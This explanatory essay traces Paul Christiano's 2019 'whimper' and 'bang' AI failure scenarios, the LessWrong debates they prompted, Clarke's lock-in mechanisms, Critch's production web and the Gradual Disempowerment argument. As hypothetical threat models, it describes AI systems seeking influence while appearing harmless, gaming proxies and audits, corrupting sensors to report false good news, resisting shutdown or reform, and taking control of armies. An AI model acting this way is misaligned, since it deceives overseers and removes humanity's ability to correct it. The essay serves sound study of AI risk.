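# Paul Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario and its link to gradual disempowerment

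## The 2019 essay and its two endings

On 17 March 2019, Paul Christiano published the essay *What failure looks like* on the online forum LessWrong. At the time, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The essay describes two ways people could lose control of a world that relies on machine learning. In Part I, the whimper scenario, AI systems become so good at hitting measurable targets that human intentions no longer steer society. In Part II, the bang scenario, AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating and human control breaks down suddenly. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans could lose influence without any seizure of power, cites the essay.

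Christiano pictured many AI systems at work across business and government, doing jobs that people had given them. He thought failure would probably not look like the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) had described a version of that picture without the malice. People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

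Both parts of the essay describe what Christiano considers the most important problems that remain if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe (paulfchristiano, 2019). Someone who expects people to solve intent alignment can therefore accept the whole argument and still be optimistic.

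### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Christiano said in the essay that none of its concerns were new, and the main idea of Part I is older than modern machine learning. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about, and it works fairly well until someone starts trying to improve the number itself. For example, a police force cannot observe all crime, so it counts reported crimes.

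The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised the version that most people now call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a similar warning about schools in 1976. He wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators of learning under normal teaching, but lose that value once the scores become the goal.

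*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways a measure can fail. In regressional failure, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone misses some better ones. In causal failure, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't produce it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In adversarial failure, other people or systems game the measure for their own ends. Extremal failure, which bears most directly on stronger AI, occurs when optimization reaches cases far outside ordinary experience, where the old correlation no longer exists. The change can come abruptly as a system scales up, which makes it hard to anticipate, so a measure's good record under weak optimization is poor evidence that it will hold up under strong optimization.

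Goodhart's law does not by itself determine how much damage optimizing a proxy does. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between goal and proxy. They model optimization by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m without limit. Suppose G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves, and G has three times the variance of ξ. By their formula, the expected value of G then rises about three quarters as fast as m. The correlation between M and G among the top-scoring cases falls towards zero, but people still get more of what they want, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

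They reach the opposite result when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more likely than under a bell curve, and when large errors tend to coincide with low values of the goal. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error. In one version of their example, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise separates a weak regime, where further optimization of the proxy is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

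Christiano used no mathematics, but his story depends on something close to the harmful case. If better scores kept bringing better lives, even at a declining rate, Part I would be a story about waste. His examples fit the harmful case because they involve deceiving or coercing the people whose reactions make up the score. Deception can raise a score a great deal while making the underlying situation worse. Goodhart's law and the formal work don't establish whether real institutions mostly face errors of that sort, which is an empirical question.

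### Where the word "whimper" comes from

T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925) closes with the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". Bostrom credited those lines when he sorted existential risks into four classes. He used the term for threats that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, humanity survives but can never develop into a technologically enhanced "posthuman" civilization. In a shriek, humanity reaches a posthuman future, but one that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a tiny degree.

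Bostrom's main example of a whimper was evolutionary. Machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them could run far faster than biological evolution. Those that spent resources on activities people value, which Bostrom called hobbies, would be at a disadvantage to those that spent everything on competing. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of all resources would shrink. If property rights were weaker, they could die out. A society could tax the non-hobbyists to protect the others, but societies without such a tax would outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that only a single top-level authority might be able to stop the process.

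Christiano used both of Eliot's words without naming Eliot or Bostrom, but he described a different whimper. His version starts in present-day institutions and is driven by optimization for whatever is easy to measure. The competitive trap is much the same, however. Christiano expected that some states might really slow AI down, and that they would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Part I also ends with a relative loss like that of Bostrom's protected hobbyists, in which current human values survive as one force among many and "not even a particularly strong one".

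### Part I: getting what you measure

Christiano begins by contrasting persuading a voter named Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone who wants Bob's vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that will produce the vote. Either method suits any goal that people can measure easily over a short time. Someone helping Bob decide can't judge from quick results whether the help was good, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data is still useful, but the helper needs that same understanding to know what to learn from it.

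Similarly, raising people's reported life satisfaction is different from helping them live good lives, and increasing someone's wealth on paper is different from increasing their effective control over resources. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and existing institutions favour them. Machine learning adds to this advantage by letting people test huge numbers of strategies and search vast ranges of actions. In Christiano's account, it does not improve people's understanding to a comparable degree. People now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expects such reasoning to grow weaker relative to reasoning honed by trial and error, until easily measured goals determine society's direction.

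In Christiano's scenario, people try to harness the new power by building proxies for what they care about, and he describes how four of these proxies stop serving their purposes. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and eventually earn that profit mostly through manipulation, capture of regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in these companies and sometimes try to use the proceeds to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an impact. Law enforcement drives down complaints and raises the reported sense of security by hiding its failures and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and in time they do this by undermining the public's ability to perceive problems at all. The investors' case matters most for the question of control, because it means that even the people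 who own the machines do not get what they want from them.

To illustrate the police case with invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, which gives the police 600 reports. The city uses a machine-learning system to find policies that lower the number of reports. Better patrols would cut crime by 5%, leaving 950 crimes and 570 reports. A longer complaint form would prevent no crime, but it would discourage some victims from reporting, and the reporting rate would fall to 50%, leaving 1,000 crimes and 500 reports. The patrols would lower the number of reports by 30 and the form would lower it by 100, so a system that ranks policies by reports would pick the form, even without any intent to deceive. If the city can adopt only one policy, it would then miss the chance to prevent 50 crimes.

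Now suppose officials find out about the form and replace the old measure with a survey that asks residents whether they feel safe. The form no longer helps. Half of the residents say yes at first. Better patrols raise this to 52%, since few people notice a 5% drop in crime, while a publicity campaign that shows arrests and leaves out unsolved cases raises it to 60%. The system picks the campaign, and the city still has 1,000 crimes. Officials could then ask residents whether anyone has robbed or attacked them in the past year. The campaign wouldn't change those answers, so the system might choose the patrols, at least until its search found a way to influence who answers the survey or what they are willing to admit.

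Christiano grants that such repairs will work for a while. People will recognize problems, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions on manipulation and abuse. But eventually the whole system becomes too complex for people to fix directly by reasoning about it. Repairs must then be found by trial and error, which requires a measurable target too. In the invented city, officials might have thousands of automated services to supervise and use another AI system to choose the metrics for all of them. They would have to judge that system by something they can count, such as the number of scandals in a year, and selecting on that basis would favour metrics that keep scandals hidden. This is the original problem one level up, possibly over a longer timescale. Christiano writes that eventually millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals collectively oppose any large-scale attempt at a fix.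 This leads to lock-in, the point after which nobody can correct the situation, without anyone having planned it.

Christiano doubts that everyone will ever agree that things have gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense that something is off and may support populist reforms, but the reforms will mostly be badly aimed. Educated elites will disagree in good faith, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time. The forces that take control away from humans will resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying or agents who serve themselves at the expense of those they work for. People could reasonably ask whether AI systems' goals are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Because appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals, the usual signs of success will become much less reliable.

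### Part II: systems that seek influence

The failure in Part I requires only a badly chosen target. Part II concerns influence-seeking systems, which act to gain or keep power over events, whatever task people gave them. Christiano compares them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread once they exist, and can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. He meant "influence" broadly, and in the comments he gave control of the military as a central example.

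The argument starts from the fact that machine learning tries out an enormous number of policies, or rules for deciding what to do, and keeps and refines those that score well on some objective. If some of these policies come to understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to reach a goal, a policy that seeks influence would also score well, because doing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. From the score alone, designers could not tell it apart from a policy that simply does what they want.

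Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, which suggests that influence-seekers are more common. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour while influence-seeking was still too crude to score well. This reassured him only partly, because if a system still had an imperfect conception of its goal once it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively, a slight increase in influence-seeking would improve its score just as well as a slight improvement in that conception. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

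Removing influence-seeking systems would be hard. If people give more power to systems that seem nice and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining power. Suppression works only while those doing it understand more than the systems they are trying to catch. Once AI systems reason better than humans, suppression has to be automated, but the automated suppressors come from the same kind of training and are under the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

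Influence-seeking systems would behave well for a long time, because being useful and looking harmless would help them gain influence. Failures would happen occasionally. For example, an automated corporation might run off with its money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People would generally understand the danger, but it would be hard to measure and expensive to reduce, and they might not act without a clear warning. Christiano adds that stopping small failures early could mean that no medium-sized warning ever comes.

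The bang follows once society can no longer recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Past that point, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the failure to come at a time of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes others further from the conditions of their training, and they fail too. Frightened people and collapsing institutions add to the disorder. Unlike an ordinary accident or war, the failure leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of.

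He also describes a bloodless variant. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, their leaders' authority comes to depend on complicated machinery that no one fully understands. One day a military leader issues an order and nothing happens. The leader may panic and try to respond, but any response depends on the same machinery and can fail in the same way. Influence-seeking systems might also reach a similar position by entirely legal means, or by manipulation.

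### How the whimper and the bang compare

| | Whimper scenario (Part I) | Bang scenario (Part II) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI systems optimize proxies that have come apart from what people want | Training produces systems that seek influence, whatever their task |
| Speed | Gradual, with no clear turning point | A quiet build-up, then a rapid breakdown |
| Visibility | People disagree about whether anything is wrong | Probably obvious destruction, though the bloodless variant may show little until an order fails |
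| Chance of recovery | Real at first, then shrinking as repair itself becomes automated | None after the breakdown |

The difference in recovery is smaller than the table may suggest. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing the arrangement. Counting the AI systems as people, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it. On this view, the decisive loss can happen while life still looks normal, and a later catastrophe would only reveal it.

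The causes are also not fully separate. When an automated police force starts hiding evidence, an observer may be unable to tell whether it is pursuing a bad proxy or has stopped pursuing the proxy altogether, and Christiano says there is no clean line between the two cases. The scenarios can also follow one another. If influence-seeking systems become established in the world of Part I, that world can shift rapidly into Part II, where humans lose control entirely. The whimper would then come before the bang, and Christiano conceded in the comments that, to an onlooker, the period Part I describes "could be pretty brief". He had focused on it because he thought it included the last moments when people could still have changed the outcome.

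How long that period lasts depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano wrote that he was scared even if the world had several years, and that faster progress would make both problems worse. The essay assumes that people have put AI to work fairly broadly before control fails, which he acknowledged becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to the sudden takeover he had called a caricature. The same basic problems would play out inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Proxies could still diverge from what people want, and training could still favour influence-seeking, but the voters, investors and police forces of Part I would have little time to take part. This caveat matters more now than in 2019, since Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul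 Christiano*, that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

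## The dispute on LessWrong, 2019 to 2024

### Military force and the length of the whimper

The essay's calm tone misled some readers about how violent its futures would be. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, wrote that Christiano's phrasing led people to imagine that no robot army would ever seize control. Shulman expected every army that mattered to be robotic by then. He thought AI systems pursuing bad proxies or seeking influence would end up in control of those armies, and that even a united humanity could not fight back.

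His example was an article by Dylan Matthews on the news site Vox. Matthews wrote that Part I is about humans becoming irrelevant, not exactly extinct. He described the aftermath of Part II as a broken society in which persuasive machines keep giving advice. He had taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, the kind a startup founder needs with investors. Shulman replied that Christiano meant power more broadly, and that systems selected for gaining power come into conflict with humans when conflict is to their advantage. Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and said he should change the word, though he thought the article was more accurate about Part I.

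Christiano still didn't want to put robot armies at the centre of the story. He thought failure would probably come before AI systems could beat a united humanity in a clean war, since there are easier ways to fail. Talk of armies might also make unity and stability look like a solution, when he thought they would only provide more time. Shulman answered that AI would control the means of coercion either way, and that knowing this helps people understand where the story ends. Christiano then conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state and that his phrase about obvious destruction was an understatement.

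In Part I, where the only problem is specifying goals, Christiano did not expect AI to kill people in the short term. Developers could train an AI system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. People would give a low rating to a video of robots killing someone, so the system would avoid actions that lead to one. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and the facts needed to see the problem would be too complicated for humans to follow. Christiano thought that people who see the task as stopping AI from killing everyone tend to be optimistic about solutions he considered totally inadequate.

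Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how this kind of training could fail. An AI system rewarded for good-looking video can tamper with the camera, perhaps through an outside attacker, which may be much easier than improving the world. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. He suspected that they also differed in general optimism. An optimist will think the most realistic failures are near misses, in which people have at least dealt with the overt dangers, while a pessimist will expect complete failure.

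Christiano gave way on duration, writing, "In that sense Part I is misleading." He said the most misleading part was its last sentence, which looks ahead to humans spreading through the stars. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of extremely fast technological change, and a robot takeover to follow soon after people lost the ability to steer. The gap might be on the order of a year, he suggested, depending on how early alignment went wrong. He added that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

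Shulman thought such halfway worlds were unstable. People who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to align AI better, and would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. People who had lost the power to reverse such harms would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a lasting mixture only as a patchwork of states, for example if AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed under human control.

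The commenter SoerenMind objected that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. People could rely on the answers if they could check them, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along. This is a good objection because Part I depends on people losing the ability to tell good work from work that merely scores well. But it is only a reason to think the bad outcome is more likely, not to expect a long whimper. Christiano's later wording also makes it harder to read the scenario as peaceful. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he used "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment.

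### Whether AI makes the problem worse

Other commenters wondered whether the story needed advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, asked in a comment on *What failure looks like* whether Christiano had described the present. He thought the problem was already bad before machine learning, and that existing systems had made it much worse. He thought civilization had little ability left to obtain anything that a short feedback loop can't measure. He also saw something like Part II in algorithms, companies and media properties that attract support because they already have it. He then asked what anyone should do if the collapse had already happened.

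Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of large-scale future suffering, also saw these problems as familiar but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that humans already optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organizations, and usually manage to keep influence-seeking people and companies in check to some degree. Difficulty with hard-to-measure goals seemed to him a limitation of current machine learning that a system with general intelligence could overcome. He concluded that advanced AI might make these long-standing problems better or worse, and that it was hard to predict which.

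Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to trial and error and to search over predicted results, and that both need a result someone can score. He agreed that AI in general need not be better at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming this limitation would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. Part I is therefore a forecast about AI trained on results that someone can score, and it is much less convincing if developers find a good way to train systems on goals that nobody can score quickly.

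Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve Part I by default. He thought the story assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people with capable AI would naturally use it to reason better. Christiano had been promoting that approach himself, but his example of Bob the voter illustrates the difficulty. If developers train AI advisers on whether users feel better informed, the advisers may learn to produce that feeling without informing them. Shah's optimism therefore depends on whether people can recognize good advice, at least with the help of AI they already trust.

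In December 2019 a LessWrong user, Grue_Slinky, raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, but said that none was decisive. One, based on history, was that people usually apply a new method too widely, soon notice where it fails, and stop before it does large-scale harm. The example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems made up of linear equations and inequalities. He later used it to plan his own diet, and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

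One reply was that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has little historical precedent. Another was that Dantzig could ignore his computer's advice, while the systems in Part I act with some autonomy and can do unexpected things before anyone notices. The 500 gallons of vinegar was also an obvious error, while a fall in reported crime looks just like success. Dantzig's story shows that people correct errors they can see, which Christiano accepted for the early part of his scenario.

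The second objection was that Part I should show up gradually, well before AI reaches human level, and Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence of it at the end of the 2010s. Defenders pointed to biased classifiers, since nobody can measure fairness directly. They also pointed to social media, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that algorithms built to maximize clicks change their users, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. YouTube's recommender did start out maximizing clicks, but the company later modified it to learn from human feedback, which is the kind of repair Grue_Slinky expected.

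The last objection was to using measurability as the dividing line. Deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, was also weak at learning from scarce data and at working out causes, and one could tell a story of disaster about each weakness. A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome those limits in time. The commenter also expected it to learn to do what people mean, but thought that was where it was most likely to fail. This is a reasonable basis for paying attention to Part I, though it rests more on a judgment about future engineering than on the nature of measurement.

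### Clarke's five mechanisms of lock-in

Even people who found the drift plausible could ask why humanity wouldn't eventually correct it. AI does not directly cause extinction in Part I, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets permanently stuck in a worse world than it could have had. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (September 2020), Sam Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could cause this and compared some of them with the British colonization of New Zealand.

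| Mechanism | How it prevents correction | New Zealand, 1769 to 1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up AI falls behind rivals who keep it | Each tribe gained by trading land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits | Clarke gives no parallel |
| Genuine ambiguity | People are better off for a while, and the clearest figures look good | Trade with the British made the Māori richer at first |
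| Dependency and deskilling | Society can't function without AI, and people stop learning the skills to replace it | Clarke gives no parallel |
| Opposition | AI systems hide the problem or resist attempts to change them | The British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars |

The first three mechanisms explain why people would delay. For example, a police chief may realize that a cheap predictive algorithm is unfair, but dropping it could raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career. Clarke used dependency and opposition to explain how the delay could become permanent. To illustrate dependency, he imagined research showing that electricity would make the long-term future worse. People would try to modify the grid, and some would attack the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. With AI, society might also close most of its medical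 and law schools for humans to save money, leaving nobody trained to take the work back.

Whether an AI system would oppose reform depends on how general it is. A police system whose task is to minimize complaints by the end of the day has no reason to plan a long campaign against reform, though it might still offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide a reform movement or cut funding for research on better AI. It would have a motive to do so, because being switched off would probably make its score worse.

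In New Zealand, the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the land for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Each step could look sensible to the people taking it, which fits Part I well. But the loss became hard to reverse because the settlers pursued their own aims through deception, law and force. In that respect the case is closer to Part II.

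Clarke's other precedents don't settle the matter either. Short-term incentives, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action on climate change, but physics makes the damage irreversible. Agriculture is a better example of lock-in without an opponent that resists reform. On one contested reading of the evidence, farming made average lives worse for thousands of years, yet farmers could not go back because their populations had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering and they had lost the skills. Even in this case, farming societies used their greater numbers and military power to displace the remaining foragers.

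Clarke also gave a real counterpart to the invented police figures. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime, influenced officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually discovered the misreporting, but Clarke worried that it would be harder to catch a machine-learning system doing the same. Shah partly disagreed because he thought machine-learning systems were easier to inspect than human brains. In his view, replacing individual officials with them would not necessarily make an institution more opaque, though replacing the whole institution with one system probably would.

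Clarke left open how bad the locked-in world would be. He thought it could range from slow extinction, like that of insects today, to a future in which people live better than they do now but humanity can use only 1% of the resources it might have had. He thought Christiano had something like the second in mind. The commenter Donald Hobson expected that machines optimizing almost any easily measured goal hard enough would destroy humanity, though perhaps after decades of visible trouble. In a later exchange in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke argued that the systems in Part I might leave humans alone, because even a poor proxy has some connection to human intentions. He still thought those humans would almost certainly have very little chance of ever gaining control over their future.

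### Whether lock-in requires power-seeking

In a later discussion of how AI might cause catastrophe, a commenter argued that none of the five mechanisms on Clarke's list was enough unless the AI sought power. Competition and ambiguity already exist, and the commenter saw no reason for them to become much worse over hundreds of years. The commenter considered regulatory capture mainly a problem of companies with bad values, which aligning AI with its operators would not solve. Dependency would make people unable to give up AI, but they could still repair it, as YouTube repaired its recommender. The commenter classed the remaining mechanism, opposition, as power-seeking.

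Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" were a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and wrote that he thought power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. To a lesser extent, he thought, bad proxies might also keep people from using AI on problems without quick feedback, such as improving governance. He considered this a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of an education system, rather than an existential risk in itself. His reply considerably narrows the 2019 essay. On this view, proxies can still lead society astray without any power-seeking, but society would probably recover.

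## From proxies to the replacement of humans, 2021 to 2025

### The production web

Christiano came to think that bad proxies become permanent mainly through power-seeking. If so, a world whose AI systems don't seek power should be able to recover. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described competition as another obstacle to recovery in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world and none dominates it.

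In his main story, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and it soon does almost all of the managers' work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so most automate. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with robotic factories, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The human workers retire with generous packages. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show the harm to consumers that an antitrust case requires. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too essential to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. The factories gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water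 and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then retold the story with the parts rearranged. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and regulators keep up for a while, but countries with loose rules boom and the strict ones relax their rules or become insignificant. The ending is the same each time. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that tends to reach its result regardless of which people or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

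Critch therefore argued that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company "will not be enough". People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies and states to deal with one another. He thought both kinds of work were valuable and arguably necessary.

### Christiano's second story

Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. The story resembles Part I but is more detailed, and society in it behaves quite sensibly. He described it as a case where alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected.

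Machine learning runs factories, invests money and designs weapons. People stop understanding the decisions and judge them by results, such as the balance in an account or the safety of a city in a war game. Early on, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix these problems by penalizing systems for frauds that come to light later, and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors who check the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as a problem.

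Each repair is reasonable, but together they train the whole economy to prevent any report of trouble. People ask AI watchdogs for warnings and get frightening stories whether or not there is a danger, so they stop listening. In the end machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and replace the incoming data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In the story, about three years pass between a slightly strange world and the singularity, which Christiano thought a bit fast. His own guess was between three and 30 years.

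### The disagreement over aligning each system

The two stories describe similar outward events, but Christiano and Critch explained them differently. In the comments, Christiano said that every machine in his story was misaligned. Each one looked for plans that people would judge to be good in hindsight, and none aimed to give people what they wanted. He did not mean to describe helpful machines whose interactions thwarted their efforts.

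Christiano thought Critch's story needed the same kind of failure. If a company's systems were trying to benefit its shareholders, he asked, why would the company produce for the sake of production? He argued that an aligned automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because meetings slowed the company down. The machine might warn that its decisions would become less faithful, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Each board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

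For Christiano, a standard example of misalignment is a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and worried that small shortfalls would accumulate, noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The analogy holds only if errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way, and much of the two men's disagreement was about whether that would happen.

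They also disagreed about how strong competition would be. Christiano estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income in a world where the average was 99% would lose about half their share of the economy while it grew 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of about a third. Either figure suggests that people could spend substantially on human needs without being outcompeted quickly, though their share would keep shrinking, like that of Bostrom's hobbyists. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he feared that companies aiming only for growth would win early, before anyone had negotiated limits.

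Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a few large states had the power to regulate companies, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them. This is a strong objection to the extinction ending, though it depends on leaders getting honest advice and acting on it. Christiano thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, but not to remove every existential risk from AI.

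### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, took up the question of what happens when the economy no longer needs people. They later presented the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It rests on six claims:

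1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
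4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, humans will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, permanently and perhaps fatally.

The paper's main distinction, made in its second claim, is between explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment is the influence people exert on purpose, through ballots, purchases or protests. Implicit alignment arises without anyone intending it. An army of human soldiers has to keep them willing to fight, and a company can't easily pursue a plan that all of its staff refuse to carry out. Because institutions have always needed people, it is hard to know how much of their good behaviour comes from this need.

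Taxation shows how implicit alignment could disappear. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about $35 billion. It also has a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, since better workers pay more tax. If AI companies then took over most work, revenue might rise to $300 billion, with only $4 billion coming from wage taxes. The same strike would cost the government $2 billion, less than 1% of its budget, and schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves.

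Citizens might be better off at this point, because the government could afford generous payments to everyone. They would also still have the vote. But the payments would now depend on the government's goodwill or on laws that it enforces against itself. If the government cut them to build more data centres, citizens could not threaten its income by refusing to work. If it had also automated the police and the army, it would no longer need officers willing to act against their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers.

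*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would struggle to use one system to repair another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, while cultural change alters what people buy and how they vote. A government elected to restrain the AI companies, for example, would get nearly all its revenue from them. Its voters would form their opinions from news and entertainment that AI mostly produced, and campaigners would have to raise money from people with a shrinking share of the economy. Reform would still be possible, but the usual remedies would be losing strength at the same time and for the same reason.

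### How it compares with Part I

| | Whimper scenario (Part I) | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI systems optimize proxies that come apart from what people want | Institutions stop needing human labour and thought |
| Role of intent alignment | The story assumes that people have failed to achieve it | The slide can happen even if each system does what its operator asks |
| What humans lose first | The ability to tell good results from good scores | Their usefulness, and the bargaining power that comes with it |
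| What would prevent it | AI that can pursue goals nobody can score quickly | Protecting human influence over institutions, as well as aligning AI |

The fourth claim is the closest match to Part I. A company that already profits from manipulating its customers would use AI to manipulate them better, almost exactly as happens with Christiano's corporations. The new element is that institutions depend on people. Christiano's investors lose control because their advisers deceive them, whereas citizens in the 2025 argument could fully understand what was happening and still lack the means to stop it.

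Intent alignment separates the two accounts less clearly than it first seems to. The systems in the 2025 paper follow a "local specification" of their goals, and that specification may itself be a proxy. Suppose a manager tells an AI system to increase subscription revenue, and it does so by making subscriptions hard to cancel. If the manager understands and approves of the method, the system is aligned with the manager, but the customers are still in the position that Part I describes. If the manager wanted satisfied customers and the system hid their complaints, it is misaligned by Christiano's definition, even though it met its specification.

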